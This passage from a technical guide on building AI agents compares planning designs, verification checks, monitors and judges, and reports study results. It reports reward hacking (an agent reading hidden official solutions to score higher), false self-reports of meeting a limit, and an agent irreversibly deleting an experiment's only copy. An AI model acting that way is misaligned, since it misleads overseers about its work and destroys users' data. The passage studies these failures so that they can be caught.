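| Logs | They record the arguments that the model wrote and the arguments that actually ran |

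## Choosing planning and reasoning steps

Even a well-built tool layer will run a well-formed call based on a false assumption. Whether the agent detects the error in time depends partly on when the framework prompts the model for a plan, who can change the plan, and what the model has to read before it acts.

### One false premise in three designs

Suppose a user attaches a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices and asks for the total in euros. The model treats the amounts as euros, but according to a note on the second sheet, they are in US dollars.

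In step-by-step reasoning and acting, often called ReAct, the model chooses each action after reading the previous observation. The assumption enters its reasoning at the first step, and the model reads the first sheet, adds up the amounts and answers. Nothing makes it open the second sheet, but if it happens to, it can change course at once because it isn't following a fixed plan.

In the second design, the model writes a whole plan before it has any tools, and an executor receives the plan in a fresh prompt. The assumption enters the plan before any evidence could contradict it, perhaps as "add up the euro amounts in column D", and the executor reads it as an instruction. The planner never sees the file, though the executor could still notice the note in it. The advantage of this design is that the planner might list "find out the currency" as a step, which an agent that already has a total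 may skip.

The third design separates three roles. A planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work. The rater gives the agent one more chance to catch the error. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests a version in which the actor's prompt tells it to disregard the rater's requests for more work, so an objection has an effect only if the planner turns it into a new step. The rater's prompt also doesn't mention any tool for looking things up. If the actor never opened the second sheet, the rater has no evidence against the assumption, and may well make the same assumption if it runs on the same model.

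### The GAIA comparison

Starace ran all three designs on 139 GAIA questions, which require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times with each design. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the predictions before collecting the data.

These are the accuracies on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), leaving out attempts that hit a software fault affecting only Anthropic's models:

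| Model | Step by step | Plan, then execute | Planner, actor, rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 24% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 78% |

Opus's accuracy differed by 28 points between the three-role and step-by-step designs, but this figure may be too high. It excludes 43 of Opus's 258 three-role attempts because of a fault that affected none of its step-by-step attempts. The fault occurred after the framework had removed older tool calls to save space, so the excluded attempts were probably long ones on difficult questions. Counting them as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points.

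The step-by-step agents also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Only the other two designs had identical tools, so they can be compared most directly. Neither was better for every model. The fixed plan scored 11 points higher with Gemini and 4 points higher with GPT-5.5, but the three roles scored 26 points higher with Haiku. Haiku did worse with a fixed plan than with no plan at both levels of difficulty, perhaps because its plans were poor and the executor had no way to send them back.

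Two of Starace's predictions failed. Starace expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the design, but among the Claude models this held only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst design was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Starace also expected planning first to help with questions that come with a document. It helped in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that advantage vanished once Starace excluded the faulty attempts. But there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly when working step by step, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

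When a tool returned an error on the harder questions, the step-by-step design still reached a correct answer in 38% of runs, the fixed plan in 51% and the three roles in 57%. This doesn't show that planning helps agents recover, because overall accuracy followed the same order (57%, 63% and 66%) and a more accurate agent will also be right more often after an error. The measure also leaves out silent errors like the one about the currency.

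Starace ran every model with reasoning mode off. A written plan may have replaced some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done, so the gains could be smaller with reasoning on.

### Facts before actions

A plan usually lists actions. To stop a false premise, it also has to list what the agent must know before each one. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark around this requirement, SafeActBench. If R(a) is the set of facts that action a requires, then

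a is supported ⇔ every fact in R(a) is established before a

An agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2, must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. If the agent reads $49.99 from another charge, C1, it has not established the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are equal. The refund might be correct and go through, but the case still counts as a failure because the agent was right by luck. The facts an agent must establish can also include the results of earlier actions. If the agent then notifies the customer and quotes a refund number, it must use the number that this refund returned.

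The rule covers inaction too. An agent that correctly declines a refund must first have found out why the refund isn't allowed.

SafeActBench has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only judges a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate and then act or hold back, and a program checks the log of its tool calls. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two frameworks. The ten model-framework pairs judged 78% to 98% of the proposed actions correctly but completed only 29% to 63% of the interactive cases. Over all 656 cases, success ranged from 38% to 67%.

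The interactive cases could be harder, so the researchers gave three of the pairs the same 100 cases in both forms. The pairs judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly but completed only 28% to 52% of the cases themselves. In another test, the agents had to find the evidence, but both forms gave the proposed action and only the decision counted. The gap shrank to between 5 and 13 points for six of the eight pairs with enough data. Knowing the exact action in advance may help an agent decide what to look up, which is a reason to name the action in a plan before investigating.

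Most failures came before the action itself:

- In cases where the agent should not act, 22% to 63% of runs stopped before the investigation was complete.
- In cases with a single action, 37% to 67% of the runs that attempted one did so before all the evidence was in.
- When an agent acted after completing the investigation, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten pairs.

The agents did not have the benchmark's list of required facts, so some may have applied a different standard for what was necessary. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because agents still acted in about half of the runs when the researchers withheld one decisive record. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, though this doesn't establish that it detected the record was missing before it acted. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply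 safety had no clear effect.

A framework can enforce the rule where a warning fails, for example by refusing to run the refund tool until the log shows that the agent has read that charge's status and amount. The developer must list the necessary facts for each risky action, which is feasible for refunds but not for every command a coding agent might run. Greater caution alone is not enough. When GLM-5.2 ran in a different framework, its failures from acting too early fell from 66% to 29% of single-action cases, but its failures from not acting at all rose from 1% to 37%.

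### Repairing a plan during the run

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, propose a way to repair plans without starting over. PIVOT compares the plan with what actually happened, looks for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest. In practice, the framework adds four prompts to an ordinary run:

1. Plan: before using tools, the model lists the facts it needs, where it will get each one, what a successful result looks like, and which steps depend on others.
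2. Inspect: after every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with its expectations and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
3. Evolve: after a failed call, it must diagnose the cause and name a different approach. This happens at most three times.
4. Verify: before the final answer, it rereads the request and checks the answer against every requirement.

In the spreadsheet example, the first prompt could make the model list the currency as a fact to find. Otherwise, the later prompts help only if the agent has already opened the second sheet or opens it at that point.

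Zhang and colleagues tested five models on travel planning, shopping and GAIA. When the model judged its own work, PIVOT beat the step-by-step design in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 86.0% to 89.3% on travel and from 50.8% to 55.8% on shopping. When the benchmark's scorer identified the requirements the agent had not met, the shopping result rose to 98.3%. That is an upper bound, since a deployed agent has no such scorer, but it suggests that the agents could repair most of their errors once those errors were identified.

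The researchers also removed one stage at a time. The averages over the five models on travel planning are revealing:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Step by step, no PIVOT | 53.1% |
| All four stages | 63.8% |
| Without Inspect | 59.6% |
| Without Evolve | 53.0% |
| Without Plan | 52.4% |
| Without Verify | 50.5% |

A plan without the final check was slightly worse than no plan. The check seems to matter because some errors enter only when the agent assembles the final itinerary. In 27 of the 112 failed runs, the itinerary contradicted a tool's output, even though the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier. By default, the models did their thinking at the start and almost none at this last stage. Raising the thinking budget from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens didn't help consistently, because it didn't change when the models did their thinking.

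PIVOT cannot repair a plan from evidence that the agent never found, which is why its gains on GAIA were smaller.

Layered execution keeps the repair even more local. In *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to sort tools into up to five layers. A tool may depend only on results from earlier layers, and the language model receives one layer at a time. If a tool that reads the file's notes is in the first layer and the calculator is in the second, the agent can't use the calculator before it has had a chance to read the notes.

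The framework checks each call against its schema. If a call fails, the framework first tries simple edits, such as deleting an unexpected argument, and then asks the model to repair the call using the error message. It allows five repairs per run and keeps them out of the main conversation, where seeing its own errors could lead the model to make more.

With this design, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.5% of the tasks in a tool-use benchmark, compared with 12.2% when it used a method that searches through alternative sequences of calls and 9.5% when it worked step by step. Both baselines are very low, partly because the model often failed to produce usable calls or invented the tools' responses. Current large models rarely have this problem, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the design would help them. Zhe and colleagues acknowledge that local repair may not work well when an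 early high-level decision was wrong. Local repair also doesn't correct a valid call based on a false premise.

### Reflection without new evidence

Asking the model to review its own answer takes less computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Every model tested lost accuracy on both mathematics and common-sense questions.

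Earlier studies had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4 improved to 97.5%, since the model never revised an answer that was already right. Let a be the accuracy before the review, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

The review helps only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, c is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers, and d is the rate at which it spoils right ones. At an accuracy of 95.5%, c would have to be more than 21 times d. A more accurate model has more right answers that a review without evidence could spoil. If the correct answers are known, d is zero and the review can't do harm.

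Newer reasoning models review their work before they answer, but this has improved their first attempts more than their ability to correct them. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that their reflections mostly confirm the first answer they reach, and that training on text with a lot of reflection helps mainly by making that first answer right more often. *FoE* (2026) reports that such models fix very few of their own errors through reflection. But when a prompt told them that their first solution contained an error, they truly corrected it in 67.1% of cases and made a fake correction in 32.4%. Thinking can still prevent errors, as its effect on self-conditioning showed.

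These results are consistent with the success of PIVOT's final check, because a travel agent's trajectory already contains flight times and hotel prices that the model can compare with its draft. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar pattern on another travel benchmark, TravelPlanner, where stronger reasoning models produced valid plans about 10% of the time, and about 65% with external verifiers and critics. In the spreadsheet example, asking "are you sure?" gives the model no new information, so a more useful question is "which cell or note states the currency?", which sends it to the file.

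### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason. Raising it can lower accuracy, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks and reported that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most cases. They tested 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini.

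Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, examined eight newer models. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. Each task was run only once at each level, so the difference could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

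In other recent tests, models did better with more effort. In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% without reasoning to 82.2% at the highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.8%. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 build financial spreadsheets and found average scores of 86.9, 88.3 and 90.1 at low, high and maximum effort. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where tools changed during the run, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort. More effort therefore usually improves current models' average performance, but the gain depends heavily on the model and the task.

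A model can also score higher by changing its strategy, such as by looking up the answer. Some of the software tasks that Sun and colleagues used had the official solution hidden in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

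Higher effort also led agents to check their work more, including on tasks they still failed. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test showed that it did not. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) finds that agents often overestimated their own results and showed no sign of doing so less at higher effort. An agent that misunderstands the task can check its work many times without finding the error, because it checks against that same misunderstanding.

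Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after an outside check finds a failure. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and cost 17.4% less. The comparison favors the recommended method, which gets a second attempt and uses the benchmark's grading to decide when to take it. Two attempts at the same effort might also have done better than one. The method is still a sensible way to save money where a reliable check exists. Switching reasoning off can instead raise the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it cost more than four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 model calls rather than 5.4.

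### When a planning step is worth adding

A good plan can greatly improve an agent's performance. When *PaperArena* (2025) gave a single agent the shortest correct sequence of tools for questions about scientific papers, the agent outperformed teams of agents that had to work out the sequence themselves. But an agent's own plan may be wrong, and the agent has to write it when it knows least about the task.

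Planning is therefore most useful when the agent can tell in advance what it will need to know. In travel booking, for example, dates, prices and opening hours constrain one another, and a later choice can invalidate an earlier one. Planning is also worthwhile before actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds. It helps less on short tasks. On GAIA's easier questions, Opus scored between 81% and 84% with all three designs. When each step depends on what the previous one finds, as in debugging an unfamiliar problem, a detailed plan is mostly guesswork. A fixed plan is particularly risky with a weaker model, as Haiku's results show.

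A plan should also include steps that check its assumptions. The step "add up the euro amounts" tells the executor to assume that the amounts are in euros. The planner could instead write "find where the file states the currency, then convert if necessary", which tells the executor what to check and where to look. The executor needs permission to change the later steps if the currency is unexpected, and to ask the user if the file doesn't state it. Before the agent replies, a final step can compare the total with the user's request and the note in the file.

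No study has tested exactly this combination, so a developer should run the same tasks several times with and without the planning step, keeping the tools and reasoning effort the same. If the tasks that go worse with planning share a false premise that the planner wrote down before seeing any evidence, the agent should gather evidence before planning.

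## Choosing checks: compilers, tests, monitors and other models

If a plan includes the step "find where the file states the currency", the model still has to read that statement correctly. A check adds a second judgment, which is less useful the more often it fails in the same cases as the model.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, half because of slips and half because the model misunderstood the task. A check that misses 20% of each kind leaves 2% of all answers wrong and undetected. If the check shares the misunderstanding and misses 90% of those errors, the figure rises to

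0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 5.5%

even though the check finds slips as well as before.

Compilers and proof checkers are the checks most independent of the model, because they apply fixed rules. A test's independence depends on who wrote it. A second model can repeat the agent's mistake, particularly if it reads the same information, and an agent's stated confidence comes from the model that made the error. The most independent checks are often narrow, however, so independence is not the only thing that matters.

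### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into a program a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured how much access to a compiler helps models. They gave 699 programming exercises in C to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model first had a single attempt. In a second condition, a simple framework sent the faulty code and the compiler's error message back to the model, for up to five attempts.

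The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%. A small version of Qwen 3 gained the most, but its second attempts had almost no text in common with its first. Many of the first attempts were therefore probably not usable programs, and the model started again rather than repairing them.

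On the tasks that improved most, the number of faulty programs fell from 948 to 334. Undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, fell by 87%, and syntax errors by 75%. For both, the compiler's message points to what needs fixing. Programs in the wrong language fell by only 44%. A C compiler given Python code reports syntax errors, which give the model little indication that the language is wrong.

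A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Kjellberg and colleagues manually checked the programs for three tasks, 48 in each condition. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The rest were partly correct. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so the increase of four correct programs could be due to chance.

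Later attempts also add little. By the third attempt, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they eventually got to compile.

Coding agents can usually run a compiler themselves, but some still finish with code that doesn't compile. Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, studied three open models, Gemma 4 and two sizes of Nemotron 3, in the coding framework OpenCode. Each percentage in this table is a share of the row above it, and the ranges cover the three models:

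| Attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| Produced a patch | 100% |
| Introduced a compiler error | 24–37% |
| Still had a compiler error at the end | 30–74% |
| Had an error in a file the agent never compiled afterwards | 17–38% |

Multiplying the upper limits shows that at most about 10% of all patches contained an error the agent had never checked for. More often, the agent had compiled the file and finished with the error still in it.

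Over half of the successful repairs changed only one to five lines, yet repairs used about 15% to 27% of the tokens and time in the attempts that involved them.

Du and colleagues therefore built Trellis, which checks code while the model is still writing it:

1. The framework passes new code to the compiler as the model produces it.
2. The compiler marks places where the model could start again, such as the end of a statement, and saves its own state at some of them.
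3. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis estimates the cost and chance of success of a repair from each of these places. It restarts the model at the one with the lowest expected cost, with a comment that warns of the error.
4. If further attempts would probably cost more than they save, Trellis returns control to the agent along with the remaining error messages.

Trellis allows errors that existed before the edit, and some that may come from an unfinished change, such as a call to a function the agent hasn't written yet. A successful restart also keeps the faulty version out of the conversation, where it might have caused more errors.

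Du and colleagues compared OpenCode with and without Trellis on 318 software tasks, with five runs of each:

| Model | Files that compile | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4% → 94.9% | 61.2% → 68.0% | 11.2% → 12.6% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4% → 93.9% | 65.8% → 68.9% | 21.6% → 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3% → 98.9% | 73.4% → 75.4% | 31.3% → 32.6% |

The gains in the first two columns are statistically significant, but those in solved tasks are not. Token use rose by 1% to 6%. In a separate test, the smaller Nemotron received error messages promptly, either with or without the restarts. The restarts raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8%, but the model solved 11.7% of tasks with them and 12.5% without. A developer who doesn't want to modify a compiler may therefore get much of the benefit by compiling after every edit and returning the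 errors to the model.

### Proofs and tests

A proof checker uses fixed rules to verify a proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what must be true of the program's behavior for every input. Somebody writes the specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. The checker verifies every step and rejects an invalid proof however convincing the model's explanation is, so this is the strongest check where a specification exists.

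A proof can't reveal a mistake in the specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Most requests to agents come without a formal specification, and one written by the model may contain the model's own misreading of the request.

Tests check only selected inputs. Tests that the agent writes also depend on how it understood the task, unlike tests that people wrote before it started. Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the nights of a hotel stay, and the model counts days. For a stay from 3 to 5 May, the function returns 3 and the model's test expects 3, so the test passes and the guest pays for one night too many. Kjellberg and colleagues therefore warn that generated tests need to be evaluated too.

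Such tests still catch slips and help protect the code against later changes. A developer can make them more independent by taking the expected values from the user or from an existing system. The developer can also have the model write the tests in a new conversation, from the request alone. This stops the tests from copying the code's behavior, although the model may misread the request in the same way again.

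A test of the result also doesn't show what the agent did to get there. Rahman and colleagues searched their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions and found 65, some in runs that solved the task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Three quarters of the actions were irreversible, and a pattern search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them. The check on an irreversible action has to come before the action, for example by requiring permission or letting the agent work only on a copy.

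### A monitor that withholds answers

A monitor follows a run and can stop it or withhold its answer. Gurram tested one that uses two rules and no language model. It withholds the answer after a second rejected or failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any observation. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share that the agent answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

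Withholding answers at random would also have lowered this share. If w is the share of wrong answers and a is the share of answers withheld, random withholding leaves

w(1 − a) = 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

About 19 of the 23 points thus came from answering less often, and only about 4 from choosing which answers to withhold. Without the monitor, the agent gave wrong answers on 85% of the 139 tasks that the first rule stopped, but on only 24% of the 62 tasks that the second rule stopped. The second rule did worse partly because it wrongly flagged list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values.

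These figures come from the string match, which Gurram's other experiments had shown to be unreliable. When he rescored the runs with his validator, even the small advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld the answer on 186 scorable tasks. The agent had got 100 of these wrong without the monitor, while a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41. Some of this is variation between runs, but the result is not evidence that the monitor picks out wrong answers.

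The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per run, which is negligible. Its main drawback is that it withholds some correct answers. Anyone who evaluates such a monitor should report how many correct answers it withholds and compare it with withholding answers at random.

### Models that watch or judge a run

A language model can look for errors that no simple rule describes. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a trajectory, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. They tested it on 2,659 partial trajectories from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

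The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time. But its median lead time was zero, meaning it typically flagged a failure only once recovery was no longer possible. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures earlier than that. Stopping a run when the alarm is raised can still save many steps, because most failed agents carry on for a long time. Half of the runs in the test had failed, so with an agent that fails less often, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

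Recall, the share of doomed runs that the monitor caught, was 18.2% when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the core requirements. The benefit depended on the cause of the failure:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Lack of competence | 12% | 30% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
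| Environment | 38% | 42% |

A monitor can detect an obstacle in the environment from the agent's behavior, but it can't detect an ignored requirement unless it has been given that requirement. Giving the monitor the full request is therefore an easy improvement, though the monitor still misses most failures.

A judge that reads the whole run has an easier task, but locating the error remains difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first error in failed runs. The models identified the exact step in 7% to 27% of software runs and 23% to 32% of terminal runs. They did better on biology runs, which were much shorter, and GPT-5.5 reached 63% there. Judges were often close to the right step. When an answer within three steps counted as correct, GPT-5.5's result on software rose from 22% to 49%. An approximate location is useful to a person who will read the nearby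 steps, but less useful to a framework that must decide automatically where to restart.

Judges did better at saying whether a run contained an error at all, although the scores flatter them. Rahman and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score on software tasks, 69.9%. But 306 of the 600 runs contained an error, so a judge that flagged every run would have 51% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 67.5%. The other five models scored below this baseline. On terminal tasks, flagging every run would give an F1 score of 85.7%, and the best model reached 88.2%. The models erred in opposite directions on software tasks. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. The same caution applies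 to models that review finished code.

Training helps more than size. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step. Scout first learned from written explanations of those labels, and then from rewards for its own verdicts. On a failed run, most of the reward was the product

R = R_c × R_i

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout marked as correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it marked as wrong. With an average of the two, a judge could mark every step as correct and still receive half the reward. The product gives that judge nothing.

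Scout located first errors better than the much larger models. Rahman and colleagues also used it to choose among several finished runs of the same task by keeping the one it considered most likely to be correct:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | Run chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

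On the biology tasks, the score rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini there is about five tasks. Rahman and colleagues note that most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which probably explains why it helped most there. Developers with other kinds of tasks would probably see something closer to the smaller gains.

Choosing among runs also multiplies the cost of the agent, by five on Terminal-Bench and by about three on SWE-bench. Each attempt needs a separate copy of the environment, which is possible when an agent is writing a patch but not when it is sending emails to a customer.

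### Helpers for known failures

A developer could add every available helper to an agent, but this can make it worse. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, instead choose helpers based on how a particular model fails. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. Four models then examine each failed run, each looking for one type of problem:

- breaking a rule of the business
- taking the wrong information from a tool's output
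- misunderstanding the conversation or inventing facts
- stopping before the task is complete

Another model decides which of these caused the failure, and yet another picks from six helpers, including a memory of the user's requests, a planner and a component that extracts the relevant rules. When the agent runs again, only the chosen helpers add information to its prompt before it acts.

Saeidi and colleagues tested four Qwen models on simulated airline and retail customer service. The agent did worse than a plain step-by-step agent in four of the eight combinations of model and domain when all helpers were on, but better in seven when only the chosen helpers were on. The exception was Qwen3 32B, which solved 26.8% of airline tasks with the chosen helpers and 30.4% without any. The chosen helpers increased token use by about 30%, compared with 50% to 58% for the full set.

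Another possible explanation for the smaller models' gains is that the helpers ran on Qwen2.5 72B, so a model with 4 billion parameters was getting advice from one 18 times its size. When the 72B model was the agent, its success rose by 4.8 points on airline tasks and by only 0.7 on retail tasks. The failures that guided the choice also came from the benchmark domains used for the final scores. A developer who copies the method should diagnose failures on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

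### Reflection when the agent is unsure

The least independent check relies on the agent's own doubts. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent state its confidence in every action, from 0 to 1, and explain any concern. Both remain in its history. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent generates three new proposals that address the concern. The framework scores each distinct action a by adding up the confidence of the proposals that agree on it:

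S(a) = (1/3) × (sum of the confidences of the proposals for a)

The framework picks the action with the highest score. If that score is below the threshold, the framework restores any older history it had left out of the prompt and repeats the process.

Success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on household tasks in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on shopping tasks in WebShop. Part of the gain came from generating several proposals, since an ordinary majority vote reached 69.5% and 37.1%. Reflection without the confidence signal reached 66.4% and 33.4%.

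Zhang and colleagues write that the method corrected 14.3% of the original failures on ALFWorld and turned 3.6% of the successes into failures. Those figures match the overall gain of 10.7 points only if they are shares of all tasks (14.3 − 3.6 = 10.7). If so, the method corrected 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes, a far better ratio than reviews of finished answers achieved in the mathematics experiment.

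Reflection often raised the agent's confidence most in the runs that went on to fail, so high confidence after a review is poor evidence that the action is right. The method also can't catch an error that the agent makes with high confidence, such as the `cd` command in the website run. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between compute and success. At 0.95, the agent began to review even trivial steps, which used much more compute for little gain.

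### Repair after detection

Finding an error doesn't undo its effects. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. The agents responded to the error in 34 of them, but their responses removed part of it in only 4 runs and never removed all of it.

A rollback tries to fix an error by returning the agent to a state saved before it. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after the rollback. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information shared with other agents. The annotator made these judgments by reading the runs, and nobody restarted the agents to test them. Since agents vary between attempts, some might have written a better plan the second time.

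A rollback is more likely to work if the framework also sends the agent a message explaining what went wrong. In the website run, returning to step 2 could have led to the same failed `cd`. The message "you are in `/app`, which is not a Git repository" would have given the agent a reason to do something else. The message should include the evidence, because just telling the agent to try again leaves the false belief in place.

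The framework has to restore the files along with the conversation, or the misplaced pages will still be there. Payments and sent messages need separate treatment, such as a refund or a correction, because restoring a saved state doesn't undo them. The study provides no evidence on these cases, since in 92 of the runs the agents changed nothing outside their own environment.

### Matching the check to the error

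Wang and colleagues' annotator also judged which checks could have caught the original error in each run. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent left unused could have caught it in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, a fresh look at the environment in 43%, and a rule against storing facts without a source in 38%. Tests could have caught it in only 21%, but most of these runs involved answering questions, and the share should be higher for coding agents.

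These figures show where a check would have had access to the error, which is different from finding it. The judges that Rahman and colleagues tested had the whole trajectory in front of them and still missed the exact step in most long runs. Where a narrower check can reach the same error, it is usually the better first choice:

| Error | Check that can reach it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
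| Code that breaks the language's rules | Compiler, after every edit | Says nothing about whether the program does the right thing |
| Code that does the wrong thing | Tests with expected values from outside the agent, or a proof | Covers only what the tests or the specification include |
| Wrong argument in a valid tool call | Comparison with the user's request | Doesn't work for values the agent has to look up |
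| False or invented fact | Requirement to name the observation behind each stored fact | The source may itself be wrong |
| Unverified assumption | Fresh look at the environment before acting | Somebody has to recognize the assumption |
| Misread output | Second model that reads the original output | May misread it in the same way |
| Ignored requirement | Monitor or judge with the full list of requirements | Still misses most cases |
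| Bad plan | Comparison of the plan with the request before the first action | Can't use evidence that appears only later |
| Task garbled between agents | Comparison with the user's original wording | The original may be ambiguous |
| Repetition without progress | Limit on repeated steps | Ends the run but doesn't repair it |
| Irreversible action | Permission before the action runs | Slows the agent and needs a person or a reliable rule |

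## Comparing frameworks with the model held fixed

Many of the checks that can catch an error are part of the framework, so a developer whose agent keeps failing might switch frameworks before paying for a better model. How much this helps depends on the old framework. Replacing a bare or unsuitable one has raised scores by about 10 points, and in some cases by more than 30. Switching between modern coding frameworks usually leaves the score about the same but changes what a run costs and how it fails.

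### How to compare two frameworks

Both frameworks should run the same model, with the same settings, on the same tasks. They also need the same budget. A limit on time or money is fairer than a limit on turns, because one framework may make several model calls in a turn and another only one.

The evaluator can then compare the results task by task, as with the paired runs in error injection. If framework A alone solves b tasks out of n, and framework B alone solves c, then

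difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 642 software tasks with two coding frameworks, Pi and mini-swe-agent. Pi solved 21 tasks that mini-swe-agent did not, and mini-swe-agent solved 15 that Pi did not. Pi's solve rate was therefore 0.9 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

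By the same formula, a small benchmark gives only a rough estimate of the difference between two frameworks. If the frameworks get different results on 15% of the tasks, the 95% confidence interval is the measured difference plus or minus about 3 points with 640 tasks, and about 11 points with 50.

Two runs of the same framework also produce different results on some tasks, so each framework should attempt each task several times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least two models in at least two frameworks, which shows whether a framework that suits one model also suits another. The evaluator should record the tokens used and how each failed run ended, since two frameworks with equal scores can fail in different ways.

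### Evidence for large effects

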